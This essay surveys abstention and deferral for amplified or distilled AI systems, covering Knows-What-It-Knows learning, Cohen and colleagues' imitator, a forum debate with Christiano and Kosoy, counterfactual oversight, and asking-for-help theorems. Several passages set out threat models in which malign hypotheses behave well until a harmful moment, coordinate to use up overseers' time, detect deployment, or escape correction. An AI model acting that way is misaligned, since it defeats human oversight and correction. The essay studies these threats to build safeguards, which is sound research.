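The second row is some of the better evidence that refusal can spread from stand-ins to a new subject, because none of the training problems were factual questions. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths, so a model that had started refusing every factual question would also have scored close to 99%. The share of unanswerable problems also needs tuning for each model. A smaller maths model hardly changed with 10% and needed 30%.

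Every round of a distilled model's training has to include refusal examples. If a developer first teaches the model to refuse and then rewards it only for matching the overseer's answers, the later training may undo the refusal training.

Song and colleagues' reward also trains a rather narrow kind of refusal. On an answerable problem, the model gets nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so it should guess however small its chance of being right. The model does better by refusing only when the question is probably defective. This reward would therefore give it no reason to refuse a complete, well-posed proposal for a cable car.

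## Refusing when plausible models of the overseer disagree

We can't be sure how a model trained on substitute questions will handle questions nobody thought of. Another approach needs no examples of unfamiliar questions. The learner keeps every hypothesis about the overseer that fits the answers so far, answers a new question if those hypotheses agree, and asks the overseer if they don't. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy applies the same test to a fixed set of training examples. In contrast, this learner gets an answer each time it asks the overseer, which reduces its need to ask later.

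This method suits the cable-car question because the hypotheses are about the overseer, not cable cars. A pretrained model may know exactly how close the cabins would pass to people's gardens, but one hypothesis may be that the overseer treats this as a serious harm, and another that the overseer ignores it. Both fit a record that covers only buses and trams, so the learner asks the overseer.

### Knowing what it knows

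Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set out formal rules for such a learner in *Knows What It Knows*. An adversary picks the true rule from a known class of hypotheses, then picks the questions one at a time. The learner must either answer to within a set margin of accuracy or say "I don't know" and find out the answer. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a set limit. The learner can also say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

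Because an adversary picks the questions, the guarantee holds however much they change. A threshold chosen on a calibration set has no such protection.

The simplest algorithm works when there are N hypotheses, one of them is true, and the answers contain no randomness. The learner outputs "I don't know" whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree. At least one of them is then wrong, and the overseer's answer eliminates it. After N − 1 eliminations only the true hypothesis is left, so the learner can output "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

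Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible group could need to say it 1,024 times.

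Randomness makes learning slower. The paper's formula requires about 740 tosses to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This matters for amplification because a person working with many model copies may not answer the same question the same way twice.

Some simple rules also take a very long time to learn without mistakes. Suppose plans have 20 yes-or-no features, and the overseer approves exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. A learner that always predicts rejection makes one mistake, and that mistake reveals the rule. A learner that is not allowed to make any mistakes might have to ask about every combination but one.

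### Allowing a few mistakes

That example comes from *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), which also shows how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of "don't knows". With N hypotheses and k mistakes allowed, the learner needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) "don't knows". For one mistake, a more careful method lowers this limit to about √(2N). The table gives the limits for a million hypotheses.

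| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't knows" needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | about 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The basic method that allows one mistake counts the hypotheses that support each answer. If fewer than 1,000 of the million disagree with the majority, the learner gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the overseer's answer eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If a majority answer turns out to be wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive, and the learner can then ask the overseer whenever they disagree.

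Accepting one mistake to avoid 998,000 questions is a very good trade if the mistake is tolerable. But the learner makes its mistake exactly when a small minority of hypotheses disagree with the rest and the minority is right. If that minority predicts that the overseer would consider the plan a catastrophe, avoiding the questions does little to make up for the mistake.

For some rules, the learner can make all its mistakes on the safer side. Suppose the overseer rejects any plan that has at least one of several bad features, and the learner doesn't yet know which features are bad. Using one of Sayedi and colleagues' algorithms, the learner rejects any plan with two or more doubtful features, says "don't know" and asks the overseer when there is only one, and approves a plan only if all its features are known to be harmless. Each mistake is then a needless rejection, which shows that at least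 two doubtful features are harmless. With n features, the learner makes at most n/2 mistakes, and its mistakes and "don't knows" together never exceed n.

### Giving each action its lowest plausible probability

Strict elimination stops working when the overseer's answers vary. If a hypothesis gives the overseer a 10% chance of picking the tram plan and the overseer picks it, the hypothesis becomes less likely but remains possible.

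*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) replaced elimination with weights. Each hypothesis about the overseer starts with a prior weight. Whenever the overseer answers, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that answer, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The imitator considers only the hypotheses with the highest weights, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks the overseer with the remaining probability.

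Suppose there are three leading models of the overseer.

| | Bus plan | Tram plan |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest probability | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.4. The imitator therefore picks the bus 10% of the time and the tram 30% of the time, and queries the overseer the other 60% of the time. If the three models had all given (0.7, 0.3), it would never have queried the overseer, although the choice would still be uncertain.

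As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never picks an action without querying the overseer more often than the overseer would pick it. The overall frequency can be somewhat higher, because the overseer may also pick that action when queried. If the third model is the true one, the bus plan is chosen 10% of the time without a query and another 6% through queries, compared with 10% if the overseer had decided everything. This excess shrinks as queries become rarer.

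#### What alpha does

A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a parameter. If the three models have weights of 60%, 39% and 1%, the third counts only if α is 0.01 or less. With α at 0.05, the imitator would ignore the third model, pick the bus plan 60% of the time and ask only 10% of the time. That would be a serious error if the third model were right.

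Koen Holtman, commenting on an early version of the work, gave an example of α being too large. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted hypotheses, and all but the true one predict the same harmful choice at the same moment. If α is one in 10,000, only 10,000 hypotheses count as leading. The true one is almost certainly not among them, in which case the imitator makes the harmful choice without asking. If α is below one in ten billion, every hypothesis counts as leading, and the true one's disagreement triggers a query.

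Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If α is a hundredth of w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 1%.

#### The theorems

One theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking on a given question, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

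expected sum of θ³ over all questions ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum has a finite limit, so queries have to become rarer. If θ stayed at 10%, every thousand questions would add 1 to the sum, which would eventually exceed any finite limit. Under the theorem, the imitator could still query the overseer occasionally forever, so the overseer has to remain available.

Cohen and colleagues' main result is that outcomes sufficiently unlikely under the overseer remain unlikely under the imitator. They also proved that the imitator's probabilities converge on the overseer's. The questions can change in any way, including in response to the imitator's actions, and nobody has to be able to restart the environment after a mistake. The result about unlikely outcomes also assumes that the environment and the overseer respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the overseer chose it.

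All this assumes that the true overseer is one of the hypotheses. In theory, the hypotheses can include every program that runs within a certain time, with shorter programs getting more weight. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many realistic settings no hypothesis will match the overseer exactly, and they leave approximate matches to future work.

The numerical limits are also extremely loose. With two possible actions, w at 1%, and α at a hundredth of w, the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Over a thousand questions, the limit on a bad outcome's probability falls below 100% only if the overseer's own chance of causing it is below roughly one in 10^7,000,000. So at these settings the main result is useful for things the overseer would never do, but not for things it would do once in a billion times. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit on queries grows with the fourth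 power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better limit is possible.

The imitator did much better in a toy example. An assistant at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing four yes-or-no features each time, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, the human agent whom the assistant imitates. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop fitting their preferences.

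Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. On most steps no client needed a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of requests. There were far fewer queries than hypotheses because each answer provided evidence about thousands of hypotheses. But the true model was in the class by construction, and none of the other hypotheses was built to behave well for a long time and then cause harm.

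### How many queries would it take?

Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2021) presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal its developers intended rather than another goal that produces the same behaviour during training. The main concern was malign hypotheses, which here are models of the overseer that predict correctly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage. Asking the overseer whenever plausible models disagree would catch them, but Christiano questioned how many queries that would take.

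He described a case with N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, every false hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action, and only the true one predicts the catastrophe. On each of the other decisions, one false hypothesis predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and all the other hypotheses, including the true one, recommend it.

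The learner therefore repeatedly faces cases where one hypothesis differs from all the others on what to do. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but in one case it is right and ignoring it would be catastrophic. The learner has to ask each time until the real danger has passed, so the number of queries grows in proportion to N, which is 1/w if all the hypotheses start with equal weight. Sayedi and colleagues' one-mistake method would avoid nearly all of these queries by following the majority, but it would make its one mistake in the dangerous case and cause the catastrophe.

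Christiano thought the true hypothesis's prior weight, w, was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make 1/w queries infeasible. Cohen agreed that the number of queries could be no lower than 1/w in this case, and that the limit in his own theorem was worse.

#### Kosoy's threshold

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed an algorithm that asks much less often. It assumes two possible actions and an overseer whose answers have no randomness. It also assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ, then handles each question as follows:

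1. Add up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that recommend each action.
2. If one action leads by more than ε, or no surviving hypothesis recommends the other, choose it.
3. Otherwise, ask the overseer and eliminate the hypotheses that were wrong.

If ε is 0.1, the learner would act on a split of 0.58 to 0.42 and ask about a split of 0.53 to 0.47. The malign hypotheses have too little weight to produce a lead of more than ε, so the learner acts only when it would have chosen the same action using the other hypotheses alone.

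Early on, the learner asks only when the weights are almost evenly split, so each query eliminates about half the remaining weight. It takes about log(1/ε) queries to bring the total down to around ε. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which can happen at most about ε/δ times. The total is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the formula gives about 1,010 queries, while asking at every disagreement could take nearly a million. In Christiano's case almost all the weight is on malign models, so ε is close to 1 and the formula gives about N again.

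The algorithm only prevents the malign hypotheses from deciding the outcome, which fits Christiano's view that amplification should prevent intentional catastrophes first. It does not guarantee right answers, so if most of the benign hypotheses are wrong about cable cars, the learner will confidently give their wrong answer. Kosoy also had to assume that any set of hypotheses without malign members gives safe predictions, and said this assumption needed a formal justification.

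#### The size of the ratio

Christiano accepted that this settled the question about queries for a Bayesian learner and a deterministic overseer. If the overseer's answers were random, he expected the learner to need about (ε/δ)² queries. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ itself was 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more.

His reason was that each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its weight. If the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended one needed a hundred more bits than an effective malign one. That tiny relative difference would give the malign model 2^100 times the weight of the intended one.

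Cohen expected far fewer queries because most false hypotheses are wrong about ordinary questions, so each early answer should eliminate a large share of them. Only hypotheses that predict well would survive, and the ratio of malign to true hypotheses would then matter much more than the truth's tiny prior weight. A single malign hypothesis also causes only one query, however much weight it has.

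He also thought the true model might be simpler than any malign one. A malign hypothesis has to predict what the overseer would do and also specify when to depart from it, so it seems to contain the true model plus something extra. Christiano replied that the part isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A malign hypothesis might generate its model of the overseer in that way.

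Cohen also argued that many malign hypotheses would probably make their false predictions at the same time, because some moments are much better than others for causing harm. A single query would then eliminate them all. Christiano objected that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid a moment when many others were likely to trigger a query. Cohen answered that spreading out would help malign hypotheses as a group by using up the overseer's time, but no individual hypothesis would gain from doing its share. Evan Hubinger thought they might coordinate anyway.

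Cohen's argument about early eliminations is convincing, and the travel-agency example supports it. The argument about timing is a much weaker basis for safety because it depends on guessing when hypotheses that nobody has seen would act. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure ε/δ. Cohen said he cared about the long-run share of questions that need a query, not the total number of queries. A billion queries might be acceptable for a system that answers trillions of questions, but 10³⁰ would not be.

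### Approximating the method with neural networks

Christiano's other concern was how much computation the learner would need. Training a neural network resembles searching for one good hypothesis, and the trained network usually runs only that one. Keeping enough hypotheses to include the true one could multiply the computation needed for every answer by ε/δ. Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm might keep track of several possibilities without running each of them separately. When Christiano asked whether anybody knew how to write such an algorithm, Kosoy could offer only ideas for one.

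Kosoy suggested using an ensemble of networks as the leading hypotheses. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) similarly hands control to an expert when the networks disagree. Kosoy also suggested training a second network to give the opposite answer to a question and comparing how hard the two networks are to train. If the opposite answer fits the record almost as easily, the record doesn't determine the answer. This resembles Rejectron's search for a rival classifier.

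Hubinger doubted that an ensemble would contain the right alternatives. He cited evidence that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly and probably become more alike as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, added that the networks might share the same errors and that possibly none of them would represent the true overseer, though he would still trust an ensemble more than a single network. Cohen agreed about the shared errors and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

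The main obstacle to using the method for distillation is that all the models may share a blind spot. The theorem relies on one of the leading hypotheses being exactly right, so that its disagreement with the others is enough to trigger a refusal. Ten networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model could all ignore the gardens under a cable car, and then the system would not refuse. An ensemble failed on a much simpler problem in the 2026 CoinRun experiment.

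Kosoy also suggested training a predictor on many artificial worlds, where mistakes do no harm. It would earn a positive score for accurate predictions, a negative one for bad mistakes and zero for asking. Hubinger objected that a model could score well in training while pursuing another goal, then behave differently once it recognised the real world. Kosoy replied that the model couldn't recognise the real world if that world was like a random draw from the artificial ones. Hubinger thought this was unrealistic for any competitive system, because the model could tell from internet text that it was in the real world.

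Theoretical work has also used the imitator as a component of other systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that maximises a reward but is penalised for departing from an imitator's behaviour. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to strange actions that it can't rule out, and the agent can exploit them. Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead gives an action zero probability if any leading hypothesis rules it out. The agent can then decline to act and, ideally, ask a person for help.

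### Repeated imitation and large trees

Amplification adds another difficulty because it uses imitation repeatedly. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, objected in the forum exchange that even if every distilled model stays close to its own overseer, later models could drift far from the first. Cohen replied that the guarantees for successive rounds should chain together, but that the combined limit on error would grow.

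How much it grows depends on what the guarantee covers. If there is something the first overseer would never do, then at the settings above the first model will never do it either, unless the true hypothesis drops out, which has at most a 1% chance. If each round has the same 1% limit, the chance that the true hypothesis drops out in at least one of ten rounds is at most about 10%, and a smaller α would reduce that limit.

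The guarantee is much weaker for outcomes that are merely unlikely. If the first overseer's chance of causing an outcome is one in 10^100,000,000, the theorem limits the first model's chance only to about one in 2,500. The next overseer contains copies of that model, and this chance is far too high for the theorem to give a useful limit in the second round. The existing proof therefore can't rule out that a real system would drift this quickly, though the limits are too loose to show that it would.

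Kosoy didn't consider the problem fatal, because repeated rounds are like a longer period of imitation, and the developer can make the learner more cautious and accept the extra queries. Kosoy acknowledged that after enough rounds the overseer would become too complex for any hypothesis to simulate exactly, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. Kosoy hoped to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning designed for cases where no hypothesis is exactly right.

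A single amplified answer can also involve very many consultations. Christiano considered HCH, an idealised version of amplification in which a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Suppose that at each consultation, a catastrophe is up to 1 + x times as likely with an imitation as with the real person. Over N consultations, this factor could compound to (1 + x)^N, which is about 21,000 for a thousand consultations and an x of 1%. To keep the combined factor below 3, x can be at most about 1/N, or 0.1% for a thousand consultations.

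Christiano argued that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/x. A tree of a million consultations could therefore require at least a million queries, and probably more, because the proportion depends on other factors such as the share of malign hypotheses. The learner could spread these queries over all the trees it ever works on, so that number might be acceptable for a system in constant use. Cohen doubted that a larger x would be safe. He thought the algorithm could probably achieve such a tight limit, but he had not proved it. The closest limit he had proved included a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the true hypothesis's prior weight. He was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm.

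## Sending refused questions back to the overseer

A model that refuses a question leaves the asker without an answer and is no better prepared for similar questions later. If it sends the question to the overseer instead, the asker gets the overseer's answer. The question and answer can then be added to the checked inputs, so later versions of the model can handle similar questions without the overseer.

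### The loop and its cost

In the transit example, the loop would run like this:

1. A cable-car question arrives, and the detector scores it above the threshold.
2. The distilled model passes the question to the overseer.
3. The overseer spends an afternoon on it and sends the city an answer.
4. The developer adds the question and the answer to the checked inputs.
5. The developer retrains the model on the larger record and refits the detector to it.
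6. Similar questions now score below the threshold, and the model answers them.

How much the unfamiliar region shrinks depends on what the model can learn from one answer about others. It may learn little about cabins over houses from a verdict on cabins over a park. The CoinRun experiments didn't test this part of the loop because, as Plaut points out, the agent never learned from the expert's help between levels.

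If s is the cost of running the distilled model on a question, o is the cost of an overseer's answer and d is the share of questions deferred, then

average cost per question = s + d × o

The model processes every question, including those it defers, so s applies to all of them. Suppose the overseer uses 1,000 times as much compute per question as the model. If the model defers 1% of questions, the average compute per question is 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 times what the model uses alone, or about one-ninetieth of what the overseer would use to answer everything. In the 2018 toy experiments, an amplified answer took at most ten calls to the model. With ten calls, deferring 1% of questions would add 10% to the model's compute.

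False refusals can account for most of the cost. The detector in the earlier 1,000-question example flagged 12.5% of questions, which would make the system 126 times as expensive as the model alone. Retraining would lower that, but even if every question eventually became familiar, a detector that flags 5% of familiar questions would keep the system 51 times as expensive. To reduce that to 11 times, the developer would need a false refusal rate of 1% or less, and the detector would then probably miss more unfamiliar questions.

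Deferral also produces a lopsided record, because the overseer sees only the questions that the detector flags. If the detector misses a whole class of unfamiliar questions, the model answers them without correction, and they never enter the record.

### May the model ask after deployment?

An overseer has to exist during training, but it's less clear whether the finished model may still consult it. Wei Dai, an early commenter on the scheme, had found no clear statement either way, and asked whether consultation was meant to be the primary safety mechanism or a backup. The distinction matters because a primary mechanism would fail whenever the overseer was unavailable.

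Christiano replied that a model without access to the overseer may have to act without asking. The goal is a model that tries to do the right thing given its uncertainty. The outcome then depends on the model's competence and the difficulty of the situation. Being able to ask can make the problem easier.

This makes deferral useful to the scheme but not strictly necessary. It fits Christiano's view that preventing malign failures matters more than preventing benign ones, which are tolerable, since a well-meaning model that has to guess about cable cars can only fail benignly. But this holds only if training has already produced a well-meaning model. A developer who isn't sure of that and wants deferral as the main safeguard has to keep the overseer available for as long as the model is in use.

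### Checking a random sample

Christiano also proposed counterfactual oversight, a way to keep people involved that needs much less of their input. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that randomly consults a person on perhaps 0.001% of its decisions. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. The person's feedback can arrive long after the decision, so they can spend hours on a choice the system made in seconds.

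If the overseer is as expensive as before, sending it a random sample of one question in 100,000 adds only 1% to the cost of the model alone. Christiano argued against reducing the rate to zero because people who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and because the predictor needs examples of their judgments.

Random sampling also addresses a weakness of ordinary training, in which a developer trains a model on labelled data and then deploys it on questions that may have changed. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes that the developer choose which live questions to label only after the model has answered them. If the model can't predict the choice, it can't distinguish training questions from the rest. Good performance on the sample is therefore good evidence about performance on all the questions, including kinds that the detector misses. He thought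 the full procedure would usually be overkill, but found it reassuring that there was an almost perfectly robust solution that needed fairly few resources.

The guarantee covers average behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a single irreversible mistake. At a sampling rate of one in 100,000, a mistake has a 63% chance of being sampled at least once if the model makes it 100,000 times, but only a 0.001% chance if the model makes it once. Even if the mistake is sampled, the overseer sees it only after the model has acted. If the city has already demolished the houses, the correction only helps with the next plan.

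A malign model could exploit this by behaving well until a single action would let it escape correction altogether. Christiano acknowledges that every kind of oversight requires the system's cooperation, because a flexible system would have many opportunities to exclude people.

Choosing the sample more cleverly might help. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor whose unintended hypothesis differs from the intended one only in a few strategically chosen situations. Feedback on any one of these situations would eliminate the unintended hypothesis, so the aim is to find one before the predictor has made many decisions. Christiano raised the open question of whether the predictor itself could help find them.

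Deferral and random sampling complement each other. Deferral can prevent a mistake only if the detector flags the question, while sampling can reveal what the detector has missed, though only after the answers have been given. In the example with a 1% deferral rate, also checking one in a thousand answered questions would raise the cost from 11 to about 12, which seems a small increase for an estimate of what the detector misses.

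### When the overseer is away

Both methods need an overseer who is available while the system runs. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano sketches a system that trains each morning and then works alone until the next day.

Today's questions may differ recognisably from any the model has trained on. Christiano therefore adds a second model, the distinguisher, which learns to tell training data from live data. If it gives a question more than a 99% chance of being live, the system aborts and notifies the user. He also suggests merging the two models by rewarding the main one for outputting a special "no answer" symbol when it puts that chance at 99%, which is very close to training a distilled model to refuse.

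The distinguisher must be at least as good as the model it protects at detecting questions that couldn't have come from training. Otherwise the main model might detect such a question, which the distinguisher missed, and behave strangely. To prevent this, Christiano proposes leaving the latest morning's data out of the main model's training, so that it has no more information about recent events than the distinguisher does.

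This version would refuse far too often. Any question that came with today's date would be recognisably live, even if the date had no bearing on the answer. Christiano adds two more models to deal with this:

- The synthesiser invents questions that look as though they come from the day ahead. The overseer labels them in the morning, and they become training data. If the distinguisher can spot the inventions, the synthesiser scores badly.
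- The censor hides parts of each live question until the distinguisher gives it at least a 1% chance of being training data. It tries to hide as little as possible.

Suppose the pope publishes a dated, cryptographically signed message every morning. The synthesiser could write a plausible message for tomorrow but couldn't forge the signature, so the censor would hide the signature and leave the rest.

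Christiano says the scheme is "not very good", and calls its most general form of censoring completely outlandish given the learning techniques of the time. He offers it as evidence that the overseer's absence is a practical problem and that no impossibility result underlies it. Language models have since made realistic invented text much easier to produce, but the scheme still depends on the synthesiser predicting the next day's questions. If it can't, the censor has to hide whatever is new, which may be the part that matters. For example, removing every reference to cable cars from a cable-car plan would make it familiar but useless.

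A system could instead fall back on an action known to be safe. Plaut describes a result with Sarah Liaw for an agent that can either follow its trained policy or abstain for a reward of zero. The agent always abstains beyond a certain distance from the situations it knows, even where acting would have gone well. Within that distance it follows its policy, but it stops doing so in any region where acting turns out to do harm. In longer runs, the distance is larger and the agent's average reward comes closer to the best possible. The proof assumes that rewards never drop suddenly between similar situations, and that situations keep arriving from one fixed source, so it doesn't cover a world that changes.

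### How much help is enough?

When an overseer is available, the important theoretical question is whether an agent can ask for help less and less often and still avoid catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) answers this precisely for an agent that faces T questions in a row. On each question, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Its score is the probability of getting through all T questions without a catastrophe. This measure is demanding, because a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 questions leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

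The agent never learns how risky its actions were, so it has to reason from similar cases. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that copying what the mentor did on a similar question is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do on this one. If x is the current question and x′ an earlier one, then

extra risk from copying the answer to x′ ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number that limits how fast the risk can grow.

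Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero faces some problem where catastrophe becomes nearly certain as T grows. For example, suppose plans lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 bands, and the right verdict in one band gives no information about the next. If L is 1, a wrong verdict adds an average risk of only one in 40,000, because the bands are so narrow. But an agent that asks a few hundred times has to guess in nearly all the bands. If it judges a million plans and gets half of them wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

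The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. It then keeps a weight for each policy in the class. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that were wrong. The rest of the time it picks a policy by weight, but follows its advice only if the mentor has given the same answer to a sufficiently similar question. Otherwise it asks the mentor and records the answer. So it would approve a cable car without asking only if the mentor had approved something close to it. The random queries keep the number of mistakes down, and the similarity requirement limits how bad each mistake can be.

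For an agent that describes each question with n features, Plaut and colleagues proved these limits, leaving out constants and logarithms:

expected number of queries ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

expected shortfall from the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

The rate of asking and the shortfall both approach zero as T grows, but extremely slowly when n is large. The table gives both values for a million questions.

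| Features | Limit on share of questions the agent asks about | Limit on shortfall from the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 72% | 52 percentage points |
| 100 | 97% | 93 percentage points |

The theorem's upper limit on how often the agent asks would fall to 1%, the rate in the cost example, only after 10¹² questions with one feature or 10⁸⁴ with ten. A real agent may do much better than these worst-case limits. The theorem supports the idea of asking when a question is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that the agent would ask rarely enough for this to be practical.

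Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that also try to earn a high reward in a world they can't reset. Much of the earlier work compared an agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position, so an agent that ruined everything on its first move could count as a success. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who had the same start. It proves that both the total shortfall in reward and the number of queries can grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when there are infinitely many possible situations.

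The agent needs no prior knowledge of its world and, unlike Cohen and colleagues' imitator, doesn't have to compute Bayesian weights over models. But the mentor's policy has to belong to the known class, and Plaut calls it unrealistic to assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, whereas an amplified overseer is supposed to improve each round.

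Experiments have mostly used easier settings. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they couldn't escape alone, such as having pushed an object off a table. If the robots entered such a state, they called for help. They needed fewer interventions than robots trained with existing methods. But they called for help after the mistake, which works only because somebody can put the object back. Imitation learners such as EnsembleDAgger hand over control before acting, as a distilled model would need to do when nobody can undo the damage.

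### When a few mistakes are acceptable

If every mistake is small, the developer may not need abstention. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. The model can then answer unfamiliar questions, get some wrong and learn from the corrections. It will do badly for a while whenever the questions change, but the total harm done while it adapts stays small.

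He makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to at most about

ρ × k × √T

Suppose a bad answer about bus-stop seating costs at most £100 and retraining takes effect after 100 answers. The formula then gives a total of £10 million over a million answers, or £10 per answer. Over a hundred million answers it gives £1 per answer, because the total grows more slowly than the number of answers. If one decision could do £1 billion of damage, the formula would give £100 trillion over a million answers, which is too high to be reassuring.

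Standard theory proves a limit of this form only for a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with that. The argument also depends on having a good training objective, here the overseer's judgment, and AI systems that can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control. Even in a low-stakes setting, Christiano warns, a situation could deteriorate in a thousand tiny steps, none of which people understand.

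Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on continued training. In debate, an alternative to amplification, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges. In their hypothetical scenario, an AI agent does research for its developer in a sealed datacentre. It works for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. The developer uses debate to evaluate every action and regularly retrains the agent on the results.

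The argument assumes that causing harm takes many bad actions. Suppose sabotaging the research would take at least 20 bad actions. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them bad, would average about one bad action per run, which is far too few. Without the reset, bad actions could accumulate from one run to the next. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as the worst possible one, because nobody knows which errors the judges would miss.

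Two parts of this argument fail when a single action can be disastrous. A low error rate is no longer enough, and retraining can no longer keep it low, because the first error on a new kind of question may be the disastrous one. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They suggest evaluating an agent's candidate actions before it takes any of them, which they expect to help but not fully solve the problem. They also concede that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

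Their sketch also includes a form of abstention. The debate method works only on questions where small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. It returns no answer to other questions, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

Even high stakes would be manageable with unlimited checking. *Learning with catastrophes* describes a hypothetical oracle that can recognise any catastrophe. Before each episode, a developer could run the system in every possible environment and ask the oracle about the results. For a powerful system, the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system itself, much like an amplified overseer. Asking such a team about everything is impractical, so abstention is most valuable for irreversible decisions that nobody has checked.

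A developer could set a stricter threshold for answering high-stakes questions. But the model would have to recognise the stakes correctly, and an unfamiliar plan might do permanent damage in a way nobody had anticipated.

### Is it safe to wait?

A single agent can stop when it is unsure without losing much helpfulness. In work that Plaut summarises, Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tool-use tasks and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, safety was 0.40 higher than with the ordinary instructions, and helpfulness was 0.03 lower. The instruction may have worked partly by making the models more careful. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no version that urged caution without offering the option to quit.

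Waiting is riskier if the task is urgent or the overseer is busy. Suppose an overseer can answer ten questions an hour. If five arrive per hour at random, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average wait of 12 minutes, including the time to answer. At nine an hour, the average wait is an hour. At 30 an hour, the queue grows by 20 questions every hour, so after three hours the overseer would need another six to clear it, even if no more arrived.

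An average deferral rate is a poor guide to such surges. If 10,000 copies of a model each have an independent 1% chance of deferring at a given moment, the overseer can expect about 100 questions. But copies of one model share the same record and blind spots, so one unfamiliar event could make all 10,000 defer at once, probably when people most need answers.

Self-driving taxis in San Francisco had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

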